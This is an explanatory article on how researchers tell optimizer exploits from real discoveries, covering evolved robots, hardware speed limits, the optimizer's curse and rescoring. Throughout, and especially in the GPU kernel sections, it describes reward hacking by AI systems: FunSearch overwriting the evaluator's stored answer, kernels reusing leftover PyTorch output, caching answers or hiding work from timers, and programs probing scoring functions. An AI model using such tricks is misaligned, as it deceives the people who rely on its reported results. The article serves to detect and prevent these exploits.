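# How researchers tell optimizer exploits from genuine discoveries

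## Why a high score cannot settle the question

An optimizer is any procedure that generates many candidates and keeps those that score best. Evolutionary algorithms do this by copying a population of designs, altering the copies at random and breeding from the best. Other optimizers include reinforcement learners, which find the actions that bring the most reward by trial and error, and newer systems in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a piece of code. The evaluator is whatever produces the score, such as a physics simulator, a suite of software tests, a video game, a second AI model acting as judge, or a laboratory instrument.

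Sometimes an optimizer returns a candidate that scores far higher than anyone expected, or that scores well in a very strange way. Even a very high score does not show whether it came from a discovery, a fault in the evaluator or luck, so researchers use a set of checks to find out.

### Two robots

Nick Cheney and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to design the bodies of simulated soft robots, made of small cells, that could travel across the ground. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) reports that the simulator saved computing time by using a longer time step, the interval between physics calculations, for bodies with fewer cells. Over the generations the bodies shrank to a few cells. The steps were then so long that the lowest cells could sink below the ground between calculations without registering a collision. The physics engine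 corrected the error by pushing the buried cells back up, which gave the robots free energy that made them vibrate and drift swiftly along. Cheney's team had to add damping at ground contact, raise the minimum body size and change the formula for the time step.

The second robot had six legs. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, wanted it to recover quickly from a broken leg, so they first built a large library of gaits in simulation. They described each gait by the fraction of time that each foot spent on the ground, rounded to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, which gives 5⁶, or 15,625, kinds of gait. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, keeps the best candidate found so far of each kind, in this case the one that travelled farthest in five seconds. It found gaits for about 13,000 of these kinds.

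One slot was for a gait in which none of the robot's six feet ever touch the ground. Lehman and colleagues report that the team thought this was impossible, but then found the slot filled. The video showed the robot flipping onto its back and walking on its elbows with its feet in the air.

Both results looked impossible, but only the first was an exploit. Cheney's robots moved because the simulator got the contact between body and ground wrong. Cully's robot met the slot's requirement in a way nobody on the team had thought of. It did benefit from a scoring rule that ignored the first few tenths of a second, when the robot was still on its feet. The researchers had a good reason for that rule, since they wanted to measure the settled gait and not the starting position.

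### Why selection finds flaws as readily as good designs

A candidate's score can be written as *S* = *V* + *F* + *E*, where *V* is the quality the evaluator is supposed to measure, *F* is whatever the evaluator's flaws add or take away, and *E* is random error. The optimizer ranks candidates by *S* alone. If one candidate gains two points through a better design and another gains three because a simulator flaw lets its feet sink into the floor, the optimizer keeps the second and generates new candidates from it.

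Selection also favors flaws that raise the score. Even if *F* averages zero over all possible candidates, it will average above zero among the winners, because candidates that gain points from a flaw are more likely to be selected than those that lose points. The same holds for *E*. A longer search gives the optimizer more chances to find a candidate with a very large *F*.

Whether a search ends up with a large *V* or a large *F* depends a good deal on which is easier to reach, and Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the task. One of their cases suggests why ease matters so much, although it involves no flaw. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for small two-wheeled robots that had to drive towards a light. They wondered whether evolution would find the textbook solution, in which each light sensor drives the opposite wheel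 and the robot steers smoothly to its target. Many of the robots instead reached the light by spinning in eccentric loops. Analysis showed that spinning controllers took up an extremely large part of the space of possible controllers, while the textbook solution took up a tiny part because it needs a delicate balance of settings. Spinning also coped better with differences between individual robots. A search tends to return the kind of solution that is plentiful, so it will tend to return exploits where working exploits outnumber working designs.

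Dharna, Lu and colleagues write in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that optimization "does not distinguish between a brilliant insight and a clever loophole," and a single optimizer can produce both. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes and revises short programs, made the largest improvement in 20 years to a lower bound in the cap set problem, which is to find how many points one can pick from a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, told Dharna, Lu and colleagues that, over time, FunSearch also produced programs that returned numbers of the wrong type or triggered edge cases in the scoring code. He said it also found the place in memory that held the correct answer, which the evaluator compared with its output, and changed that answer to one that was easier to match.

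### Five verdicts

Once researchers have looked into a surprising result, they can reach one of five verdicts.

A high-scoring candidate may be an exploit, meaning that it scores well because of a flaw or gap in the evaluator, without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Exploits are also called reward hacking or specification gaming. Dharna and colleagues divide them by the repair they require. Researchers must change the scoring rule if it rewards the wrong thing, or fix the environment if the rule is reasonable but the environment has a bug or a missing constraint, as with Cheney's simulator. They concede that the line between the two is fuzzy, since the rule and the environment together define the task.

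A lucky winner is a candidate that scored highest mainly because the random error in its score was favourable. This can happen even when the evaluator has no flaw. If a thousand equally good candidates are scored with normally distributed error, the highest score will on average be more than three standard deviations above that candidate's true value.

Some results are real but unwanted. Researchers at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to control the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor that holds hot plasma in a magnetic field. The first successful controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had not thought possible. It relied partly on coils meant for another purpose, and using them this way put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. According to Martin Riedmiller, a lead researcher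 on the project, the physicists agreed that the strategy was new but asked the team not to use it again. The team then successfully retrained the controller without those coils. Unlike an exploit, the original strategy really did keep the plasma stable. A lens system in Lehman and colleagues' collection also seems to be real but unwanted. It beat two earlier families of designs by a factor of two and met every formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

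A result can also be real but already known. Dharna and colleagues describe learning agents that played the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. Without any prompting, the agents arrived at tit-for-tat, a strategy long familiar to game theorists. In a follow-up experiment, other agents arrived at a form of extortion that theorists had described only about a decade earlier. Some results are only partly new. A search program written by the physicist Mario Krenn designed an optical experiment that beat what he had thought was an absolute limit. The trick behind it dated from 1991, but nobody had applied it to quantum entanglement before.

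The last verdict is genuine discovery, which means that a candidate achieves the intended goal in a way nobody expected. The standard example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Onlookers suspected that the operator had made a mistake, but strong players have since adopted the idea in their own play.

### How the verdict depends on intent

Whether elbow walking is an exploit or a discovery depends on what the researchers wanted. Lehman and colleagues listed it under "Unexpected, Yet Valid, Solutions", but six years later Dharna and colleagues grouped it with exploits. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune co-wrote both collections, and Clune also co-wrote the robot paper, so ignorance of the facts cannot explain the difference.

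Dharna and colleagues also mention a humanoid from an experiment by Sumeet Batra and colleagues. Simulations of walking humanoids usually end the trial when the torso drops below a certain height. Batra's team removed this rule to see what gaits would appear. The humanoid immediately fell over and pushed itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet barely touching the ground. This gait is an exploit to someone who wants a robot to walk upright, but a discovery to Batra's team, who wanted to collect as many different gaits as possible.

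By the same reasoning, Cully's purpose is a reason to count the elbow walker as a discovery, since a gait that needs no feet could suit a robot with damaged ones. Two other facts complicate the case. First, the team treated flipping over as a failure on the physical robot. The camera that measured the robot's progress was mounted on its top side, and its readings could be several metres off when the robot turned over, so Cully and colleagues counted any distance below zero or above two metres as zero. Second, *Competitiveness of MAP-Elites against Proximal Policy Optimization on locomotion tasks* (2020) reports that a reinforcement learning method, a quite different kind of optimizer, also often flipped a simulated six-legged robot onto its back and walked it upside down. That makes luck an unlikely explanation, but the paper links the gait to a peculiarity of the robot model, in which parts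 of the lower legs stick up above the knee joints. Whether elbow walking reflects the real robot or only the model depends on whether the built robot's legs have that shape. If they don't, the gait looks more like an exploit.

Often nobody has stated the goal precisely enough to decide such a case before a surprising result appears. The Lausanne physicists had no written rule against using those coils, because no engineer would have thought of using them. The lens designers had not set a maximum thickness. Experts leave requirements out of an evaluator when they seem too obvious to include, and notice the omission only when they see a strange result. The risk is that someone who defines the goal after seeing a result can choose a definition that suits it.

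### What the checks have in common

In all the checks, the researcher changes or removes something that an exploit would depend on and a genuine discovery would not, then sees whether the result still holds. In terms of the sum above, the researcher tries to leave *V* unchanged while altering *F* or drawing a new *E*.

For the soft robots, the obvious test is to run the same bodies again with a short time step. Robots that get their speed from sinking into the floor should lose it, while a body that really crawls should keep crawling, because real ground has no time step. If researchers suspect luck, they can measure the winner again with a new random draw.

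Rescoring a result under changed conditions works only if someone judges which changes should not matter, and the evaluator cannot make that judgement. A good gait should survive a change of time step, but it may well fail if the shape of the legs changes, so failing after that change does not show that the gait is an exploit. Krenn could not have learned from rescoring that the trick dated from 1991, and the DeepMind team could not have learned from it that its controller was straining the machine. Finding such things out requires knowing the literature or asking the people who run the equipment.

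### Where the cases come from

Much of the evidence on these questions is anecdotal, and for a long time researchers shared it mostly by word of mouth. Lehman and colleagues give several reasons. Surprise is subjective and fits poorly in a scientific paper. The surprising behaviour often hindered work on the question under study, so the team fixed the bug and moved on. Journals also expect authors to report the final, successful experiments as if they had run no others.

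To record these stories, Lehman and colleagues sent a call to the mailing lists of the digital evolution community, whose members run evolutionary algorithms on computers. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes, covering the work of more than 50 researchers. The experimenters gave the accounts themselves and became co-authors. The organizers sorted the anecdotes into four groups: scoring rules that rewarded the wrong thing, bugs that evolution exposed, valid solutions that exceeded the experimenters' expectations, and results that resembled something in biology.

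Dharna and colleagues published a sequel in August 2026 that covers the rest of machine learning. They posted their call on social media and in their own networks, and wrote directly to researchers who they thought had a good story, including some who had told them one at a conference. The call asked for cases in which AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", so the mix of cases is weak evidence of how common each verdict is. Of the 26 anecdotes, 16 are newly documented. The other ten were already public, in interviews, blog posts, papers, a technical report and a Twitter thread. For some of these, the team asked the researchers for unpublished details.

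## Limits that flag a score as too good to be true

The quickest way to check a surprising score is to ask whether any candidate could legitimately achieve it. If researchers know that true quality, *V*, cannot exceed a ceiling *C*, and a candidate's score *S* is above *C*, then at least *S* − *C* of the score must come from evaluator flaws or random error. They can reject the score before reading the candidate's code. An exploit that scores below the ceiling still passes this test, and a genuine discovery can fail it if the ceiling is set too low.

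Firm limits on a score come from physics, hardware and mathematical proof. Researchers also become suspicious at weaker signs, such as a hard problem that is solved in the first few generations, a sudden jump in the score after a long, slow climb, or two conflicting measurements of the same candidate.

### Free energy, early success and sudden jumps

Conservation laws limit every design. Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures that swam, and Lehman and colleagues report that some reached unrealistic speeds by twitching small body parts. The twitches were so fast that errors from the simulator's time steps accumulated and pushed the creatures along. A researcher can catch this without knowing anything about swimming, because if a creature's motion has more energy than its muscles put in, the excess came from the simulator.

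William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, hoping to find something new that resembled the buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon. They scored each arrangement with the physicists' well-vetted model of the forces between carbon atoms. The algorithm reached very low energies by placing all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the physics model hadn't ruled out that case. After a patch, the search again found excellent energies by breaking a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. Presumably they had vetted their model on arrangements that carbon might really take, but an optimizer isn't limited to those.

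In 1997, Robert Feldt was evolving control software for the machinery that stops aircraft as they land on a carrier. The plane's hook catches a cable, and the software varies the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but near-perfect controllers appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. This early success alarmed him, and when he could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, he suspected the simulator, where numbers too large to store in memory turned out to roll over to zero. Controllers that braked with enormous force triggered this overflow, so the simulator recorded a force of zero and the scoring rule rewarded them for putting no stress on the plane, the cable or the pilot.

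Early success only gave Feldt a reason to check the simulation, since some problems are easier than they seem. The simulation also showed efficient braking with zero force, which was much stronger evidence of an error because a plane cannot stop without a force.

The pattern of a jump in scores can also point to its cause. GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for faulty software, scored candidates by how closely their output matched a set of target files. After several generations, many candidates that were plainly still broken got perfect scores at once. One candidate had deleted the target files, and the scoring code gave full marks to that candidate and its peers because the files were missing. A real improvement normally starts in one program and spreads through its descendants. When many candidates' scores rise together, the most likely cause is a change in something they share, such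 as the evaluator.

### The speed limit of a GPU

Computer hardware sets much more precise limits. A GPU is a chip that does thousands of calculations in parallel, and a kernel is a program that runs on one. Most engineers use the ready-made kernels in PyTorch, a machine learning library. Many groups now have language models write faster ones, often in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming framework. They usually score a kernel by its speedup, PyTorch's time divided by the new kernel's time.

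KernelBench is a widely used benchmark for this work, with 250 tasks. An update, Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, includes a worked example of a speed limit. A kernel has to do arithmetic and it has to move data between the chip and its memory. The two can overlap, so the shortest possible time is the longer of the two:

*T*min = max(operations ÷ peak operations per second, bytes ÷ peak bytes per second)

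Multiplying two *N* × *N* matrices takes about 2*N*³ operations, because each of the *N*² numbers in the result needs *N* multiplications and about *N* additions. For *N* = 4096, that is about 137 billion operations. An H100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, can do at most about 990 trillion operations per second (990 TFLOPs) on numbers in BF16, a 16-bit format, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. The chip must also read two matrices and write one, at two bytes per number. Moving that 96 MB at 3.35 TB per second takes 0.029 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes longer, so a reported kernel time below 0.138 milliseconds is suspect.

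Real kernels should be slower than this limit, because the calculation leaves out the time to start the kernel and assumes that the chip never sits idle. The lab therefore recommends a closer look even at kernels that only come near the limit. But an exploit can beat PyTorch without coming near it. If PyTorch took 0.25 milliseconds, a kernel that skipped a third of the work and finished in 0.17 milliseconds would look like good engineering.

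The 0.138 millisecond limit also assumes the schoolbook method of multiplying matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two matrices, each cut into four blocks, with seven block multiplications instead of eight. One round of his method reduces the 137 billion operations to about 120 billion, plus relatively few extra additions, and lowers the limit to about 0.121 milliseconds. A second round lowers it to about 0.106. In practice the extra additions and data movement cancel much of the gain, and rounding errors grow. Still, a kernel that ran in 0.13 milliseconds would be possible in principle. The memory limit of 0.029 milliseconds is more reliable because every method has to read both inputs and write the answer, although a kernel could beat it if some of the data were already on the chip from an earlier run.

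### The AI CUDA Engineer

On 20 February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced a system that used an evolutionary process to write CUDA kernels. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how language models first translated PyTorch code into a working kernel and then proposed variations. The evaluator timed each variation and compared its output with PyTorch's. The system then showed the models some of the correct kernels as examples for the next round.

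The median speedup was a modest 1.34 over all 250 KernelBench tasks, and 1.52 over the 186 tasks where the system at least matched PyTorch. But on the project's web page, Lange and colleagues reported speedups of 381 times for instance normalization, a standard step in neural networks, and 147 times for multiplying lower triangular matrices, which have only zeros above the diagonal. According to Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company had already thrown out early results after finding kernels that cheated by reusing the output of an earlier PyTorch run.

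Sakana had published its kernels, so outsiders could time them. The triangular kernel was supposedly about 150 times faster than PyTorch, but they measured it as three times slower. The two measurements differed by a factor of more than 400, too much for noise or a different machine to explain.

Someone then swapped the order of the runs. The kernel had passed the correctness check in Sakana's evaluator, which ran PyTorch first, but it failed when it ran before PyTorch. Once PyTorch has finished, the software can give the next program the same memory, with PyTorch's correct answer still in it. A kernel that leaves that memory unchanged then appears to have computed the answer, but only if PyTorch ran first. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab now lists this among the common exploits.

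Sakana admitted the error within days. In a statement that Halfacree quotes, the company said the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code and other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. It apologized, said it had closed many of the loopholes, and promised a revised paper. According to a Nikkei Asia headline in Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, Ha said that the system had "cheated" and that the real gain was closer to 10% to 100%, based on preliminary results.

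Seven months later, much of the same team published *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which introduced robust-kbench, a benchmark designed to be harder to exploit. It tests each kernel with several starting states and input sizes, and times it in more than one way. The team also ran a newer version of their optimizer on 200 of the old KernelBench tasks. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49, in the middle of Ha's range, when they left out the tasks with exploitable flaws. Some of the fake speedups had been 50 to 120 times.

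### What audits found in 2026

Later audits have found similar exploits by newer models. In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) ran AI agents on 235 kernel problems and flagged 14.5% of their submissions for reward hacking. Some kernels computed the answer during the correctness check, stored it, and copied it during the timed runs. Some moved the work to a part of the GPU's schedule that the timer did not cover. Others returned a placeholder that did the calculation only after the timing ended, when the checker compared it with the right answer.

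In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, an overlapping NVIDIA team (Hari, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) worked on 59 KernelBench problems and rejected kernels whose measured speed exceeded the hardware limit. They also had a language model review the code, giving it a description of the work each kernel should do. They found that without this screening, the reported speedups would have been up to 1.9 times as large. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes early runs with apparent speedups of more than 1000 times, which its developers traced to a test program that reused its inputs.

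*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an audit by researchers at Meta and Stanford, tested seven models in May 2026. The average speedup of the best model, GPT-5.5, fell from 1.43 to 0.88, mostly because the audit compared kernels against a faster baseline, not because it caught exploits. The standard benchmark ran PyTorch without a faster arithmetic mode that any user can switch on with one line of code, which inflated the speedups of new kernels. On the middle level of difficulty, switching that mode on cut GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and hidden correctness tests cut it only a little further, to 0.85.

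Those hidden tests exposed shortcuts on 11.6% of the problems. In one problem, GPT-5.5 had to write a kernel for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The standard test inputs contained no negative numbers, so its kernel returned the input unchanged and scored a speedup of 374. A hardware limit should also flag that score, since a real ReLU kernel has to read and write every number.

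The 11.6% and NVIDIA's 14.5% measure different things, since one is a share of problems and the other a share of submissions. Both leave out anything the auditors missed.

### Genuine kernels that beat the limit

By November 2026, correct solutions were commonly beating the limits meant to flag suspicious scores. In *Omokage*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 28 models write GPU versions of 30 standard scientific kernels, with no cap on time or cost. The team calculated a hardware limit for each kernel, inspected every solution that beat it, and found 103 that were correct and used the original algorithm.

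Of these, 66 exceeded the limit on arithmetic. The team had based that limit on the GPU's ordinary cores, which work on 32-bit numbers in most of the tasks. Tensor cores, special units for multiplying matrices, run 15 to 30 times faster but take less precise numbers. Some models split each 32-bit number into a high and a low part, multiplied the parts on the tensor cores and added up the results, which recovers most of the lost precision. Lin and colleagues count a cruder method, computing in 16 bits and converting back, as an exploit unless the answers stay within a tight tolerance. Whether such a speedup counts as an exploit can therefore depend on the task's stated precision requirements.

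The other 37 got past the limit on memory traffic, in simulations that repeatedly update a whole grid of numbers. The team had assumed that the GPU must fetch the grid from memory and write it back at every step. These kernels kept pieces of the grid on the chip for several steps at a time.

That assumption came from a correction by human reviewers, who changed 9 of the 30 limits that two AI models, Fable 5.0 and GPT-6 Astra, had drafted. The draft counted each grid's trip to and from memory once per run. The reviewers counted it once per step, because the grids were too big to stay on the chip. According to the team's formulas, this made the limit about 26 times easier to beat for jacobi-1d, a kernel that repeatedly averages neighbouring numbers in a row. The fastest jacobi-1d kernel that still went through every step beat the revised limit by a factor of 12, so it would not have beaten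 the draft limit. The reviewers had replaced a true minimum with a realistic target, which a kernel can beat without cheating.

A few models beat even the draft limit by changing the algorithm. Each step of jacobi-1d applies the same linear formula, so one can work out the combined effect of all 662 steps in advance and apply it once. Gemini 4 Neon did this, and its code ran 201 times faster than the revised limit. Zhang, Wu and colleagues accepted the result, though they point out that many real applications could skip far fewer steps.

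The exploits they found were smaller. One task was to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. The random test networks had so many links of length zero that every shortest route had length zero, and four models exploited this to beat the limit by 24 to 78 times. Another task was to solve a system of equations, and the instructions mentioned a special property of the test matrices. Five models switched to a method that is fast only for matrices with that property, and beat the limit by up to 54 times. The team counted both as reward hacking, although the second group had used a fact from the instructions. After the team changed the test inputs and reran all the agents, only one solution to these two tasks still beat the limit, by using reduced-precision arithmetic.

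So the size of the excess is a poor guide to whether a solution is legitimate, since the one that beat its limit by a factor of 201 was legitimate and the one that beat it by a factor of 24 was not. Lin and colleagues therefore review both the kernel and the limit when a kernel beats the limit in their own benchmark. Their software calculates limits from the sizes of the inputs and ignores the values, so it cannot allow for a legitimate shortcut that depends on the values, such as a matrix being full of repeated numbers.

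### Ceilings guessed from past results

A critic can check each assumption behind a calculated limit, but some limits are based only on earlier scores.

In October 2026, Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel used such a limit in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*. One of their tasks, CloudCast, asks a language model for an algorithm that moves data between cloud providers as cheaply as possible. When they read through the results, they noticed that some programs searched the running software for the scoring functions, tried several plans on them and kept the best, instead of planning the transfers from the information provided. The best genuine solutions levelled off at a score of about 0.01, while the hacked ones typically scored above 0.015, so the researchers discarded everything above 0.015.

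The score is 1 ÷ (1 + cost in dollars), so 0.01 means a cost of about $99 and 0.015 a cost of about $66. The filter rejects as an exploit any algorithm that cuts the best known cost by more than a third, although nobody had shown that such an algorithm is impossible. This probably did little harm in this study, which aimed to compare search methods rather than find the cheapest transfer plan. In a real search for a better algorithm, the same rule would discard the kind of result researchers were looking for. It would also let through any hack that scored below 0.015.

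A firmer lower bound on the cost might not be hard to find. Every destination has to receive the data at least once, so the total cost cannot be lower than the sum, over all destinations, of the data volume times the cheapest price of sending data there. A program that reported a lower cost would have to be exploiting something, unless it had found a way to send less data.

Circle packing, another task in the study, shows the difference between the two kinds of ceiling more exactly. The aim is to fit 26 circles of any size into a unit square without overlap and maximize the sum of their radii. The circles cannot cover more than the area of the square, so π(*r*₁² + … + *r*₂₆²) ≤ 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the radii is then at most √(26/π), or about 2.88. If a program reports a sum of 3, some of its circles must overlap or extend outside the square.

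The best packings so far reach about 2.64. A reported score of 2.7 would beat them all, but a cutoff at the old record would reject it, just as the limit Krenn had thought absolute would have ruled out the ten-dimensional entangled state his program found. The proven bound does not rule out 2.7, and anyone can check such a result by using the 26 centres and radii to confirm that no two circles overlap.

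## Measuring the winner again on fresh samples

Unlike a circle packing, many candidates can get a different score each time they are measured. A robot starts each trial in a slightly different position, a language model can answer the same question differently, and a benchmark contains only a small sample of the questions that matter. A candidate can therefore beat all the others by luck, even with a score that doesn't exceed any known limit. Researchers usually check for this by measuring the candidate again on fresh random samples and ignoring the score that got it selected.

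### The optimizer's curse

In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described an effect they called the optimizer's curse. Even if every candidate's score is unbiased, meaning that it is sometimes too high and sometimes too low but right on average, the winner's score will be too high on average.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Assume for now that the evaluator has no flaws, so a score *S* is the true value *V* plus random error. Let *w* be the candidate with the highest score and *b* the candidate with the highest true value. Then

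*S*(*w*) − *V*(*w*) ≥ *S*(*w*) − *V*(*b*) ≥ *S*(*b*) − *V*(*b*)

The left-hand step holds because no candidate has a higher true value than *b*, and the right-hand step because no candidate has a higher score than *w*. The last expression is the error in *b*'s score, which averages zero because the random errors don't affect which candidate is truly best. The winner's error is always at least as large, so its average cannot be negative. That average is positive if another candidate has any chance of outscoring *b*.

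If 100 candidates all have a true value of 50, and the evaluator's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5, any one candidate has about a 2% chance of scoring above 60, but there is a 90% chance that at least one of them will. The best score averages about 62.5, which is 2.5 standard deviations too high. The excess is about 1.5 standard deviations with 10 candidates, 3.2 with 1,000, and 3.9 with 10,000. Because it grows so slowly, a score of 90 among the hundred candidates, which is 8 standard deviations too high, would need an explanation other than luck.

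The winner's score is most inflated when the candidates are equally good. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options whose true values were evenly spaced. When the gap between neighbouring options was zero, the winner's score was too high by 0.85 standard deviations of the error. A gap of one standard deviation reduced this to 0.54, and a gap of two reduced it to 0.21. The original paper gave much smaller figures for the last two, 0.22 and 0.05, which Smith and Winkler (2007) traced to a simulation error in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*.

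Errors that all candidates share do less harm. If every candidate takes the same test and the test happens to be easy, all the scores rise together and the ranking stays the same. This is a good reason to compare candidates on the same questions or the same random seeds (the numbers that set a program's random choices).

### Shrinking the winner's score

One remedy is to correct the winning score with a formula. Suppose that the true values are normally distributed around a mean *m* with variance *s*², and that the errors are independent of them and have variance *e*². The best estimate of *V* from *S* is then a straight line whose slope is the covariance of *V* and *S* divided by the variance of *S*. The covariance is *s*², because the errors have nothing to do with *V*, and the variance of *S* is *s*² + *e*². This gives

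expected *V* = *m* + [*s*² ÷ (*s*² + *e*²)] × (*S* − *m*)

The researcher shrinks the winner's excess over the mean by multiplying it by the ratio of true variance to total variance. The formula holds for the winner as well as for a candidate picked at random, because picking the highest score uses only the scores.

Suppose the true values in the example now vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 5, the same as the errors. The best of 100 scores will average 67.7, and halving the excess over 50 gives an expected true value of 58.9. If the true values vary with a standard deviation of only 2.5, the best score will average 64.0, but the fraction of the excess that is kept drops to a fifth, and the expected true value to 52.8. The two top scores are similar, but the first winner is on average about nine points better than a typical candidate, and the second less than three. To use the formula,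 a researcher can estimate *e*² by scoring some candidates several times, then subtract it from the variance of all the scores to get *s*².

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tested this correction on small Qwen language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model proposed four rewrites and the researchers picked the one that scored best on a small set of questions. They also scored every rewrite on held-out questions. With 16 questions in the small set, the winner's real advantage over the average rewrite was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage. In one run, the measured advantages differed from the held-out ones by 5.0 points on average. Shrinking the measured advantages, using variances estimated from the run's own scores, cut the difference to 0.6 points.

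The formula is least reliable for breakthroughs, the results that matter most to this field, because it assumes that true values follow a normal distribution, which makes extreme outliers almost impossible. In the second version of the example, the formula would give a candidate with a score of 90 an estimate of 58. The evaluator would have to be wrong by 32 points, though its errors rarely exceed 15. A researcher who relied on the formula would dismiss a genuine discovery as luck, so it is better to measure such a candidate again.

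### Running the winner again

Repeating the measurement needs no assumptions about how the true values vary. The researcher runs the winner *k* more times, with new seeds or new test data, and averages the new scores. If one score has a standard deviation of σ, the average has a standard error of σ/√*k*. For the winner among the 100 equal candidates, 25 fresh runs give a standard error of 1 point. Their average will almost certainly fall between 47 and 53, far below the original 62.5.

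This average must exclude the run that selected the winner. With four fresh runs, including the original score would raise the expected average from 50 to 52.5, a bias larger than the standard error of about 2. The bias shrinks as fresh runs are added, so it does the most harm when each run takes so much time or money that researchers can do only a few.

Selection bias can also return at this stage if researchers rerun the ten best candidates four times each and report the highest average. If the ten are equally good, that average will be almost 4 points too high. To remove this bias, researchers need another batch of runs on the final choice alone.

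*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a research agent that works on aerospace control problems and includes this check. The software first runs an unchanged baseline on several seeds to measure the noise. After the search, it reruns the top few configurations on seeds that weren't used to select them, and reports the new mean instead of the best run.

Comparing two methods takes more runs than checking one, because both averages are uncertain. With *k* runs of each method, the standard error of the difference is σ√(2/*k*). If σ is 5 points, a 2-point improvement equals two standard errors only with 50 runs of each method. Many projects use far fewer. *SERA* (2026), a paper on coding agents, analyses 78 experimental conditions with three seeds each and advises scepticism about any improvement below 2–3% with that many seeds. Typical improvements in the field are 1–3%.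 In some of the experiments, different seeds led to opposite conclusions about which method was best.

Bad luck can also hide a real improvement. An early draft of *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reported that training could not teach an agent to find the right place on a screen, because four attempts had produced no successes in 14 trials. When the team repeated the same training with five seeds, the success rate ranged from 0% to 86%. They estimate that, with this much variation, a real improvement of 7.7 points would look like a loss 33% to 44% of the time.

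What counts as a fresh sample depends on the claim. New seeds can show that a particular program works, but researchers often want to know whether the idea behind it works. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) fixed the descriptions of ideas for 31 classification tasks, generated several independent programs from each description, and compared the selected programs with fresh ones. The selected programs were more accurate by 0.38 points in one set-up and 0.45 in another, so some of an idea's apparent merit came from the particular program that implemented it. This advantage is small and not very secure. In an analysis that accounted for how faithfully the programs followed the descriptions, leaving out a single task reduced the advantage in one set-up from 0.33 points to 0.01.

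### Archives full of lucky entries

Some optimizers keep hundreds or thousands of winners. MAP-Elites, the algorithm that found the elbow-walking robot, stores the best candidate of each kind in an archive and normally scores each candidate only once. *Exploring the Performance-Reproducibility Trade-off in Quality-Diversity* (2024) gives the example of a controller that makes a robot walk 1% of the time. If the robot walks in its single trial, the controller can enter the archive. If a search tries 500 such controllers, there is a 99% chance that at least one will make the robot walk.

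A better candidate with an accurate score may then be unable to replace the lucky one. Only a luckier candidate can replace it. Flageat, Huber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Extract-QD Framework* that this can push the scores in an archive up to unrealistic values.

Flageat and Cully (2020), in *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids*, measured how noise degrades results on three tasks, including one with a simulated six-legged robot. They added small random errors to the scores and to the measurements that decide which slot a candidate belongs in. After the search, they evaluated each slot 50 more times and found that fewer than 20% of the MAP-Elites entries were in the right slot.

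In a later comparison, Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, rescored every entry 512 times and took the median. Of the methods tested, MAP-Elites usually lost the largest share of its archive's total score. On a simulated walking robot, its rescored archive was even worse than one built from randomly generated controllers. They explain that MAP-Elites keeps producing slight variations of its existing entries, so it tries nearly the same candidate repeatedly until one copy gets a lucky score.

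Scoring every new candidate several times before it can enter the archive reduces error, but halving the error takes four times as many runs. This approach also did surprisingly badly in the 2023 comparison, where it produced smaller archives on two of the four tasks, probably because it rejected early gaits that were unreliable but could have led to better ones. Letting candidates in after one trial and then retesting the archive worked much better on the hardest task, which involved a four-legged robot. The newer method from Flageat, Huber and colleagues uses 96 of its 128 trials per generation to test new candidates and 32 to retest existing entries. It takes those entries out of the archive and puts them back only if their updated averages still qualify.

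Some entries score lower on fresh samples because they are fragile. In four simulated walking tasks studied in *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (Flageat, Chalumeau and Cully, 2022), the only randomness came from the starting positions of the robot's joints, and some controllers fell over when the start was unfavourable. Scoring each candidate once favours controllers like these, because their scores vary widely and a lucky run can score very high. The spread of the fresh scores is worth reporting along with their mean, since a robot that either sprints or falls over may have the same average speed as one that walks steadily.

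The team also ran versions of these tasks with fixed starting positions, in which a controller does the same thing in every trial. Rerunning a candidate there only reproduces its original score. Researchers have to vary the starting position to find out whether the candidate depends on a lucky one.

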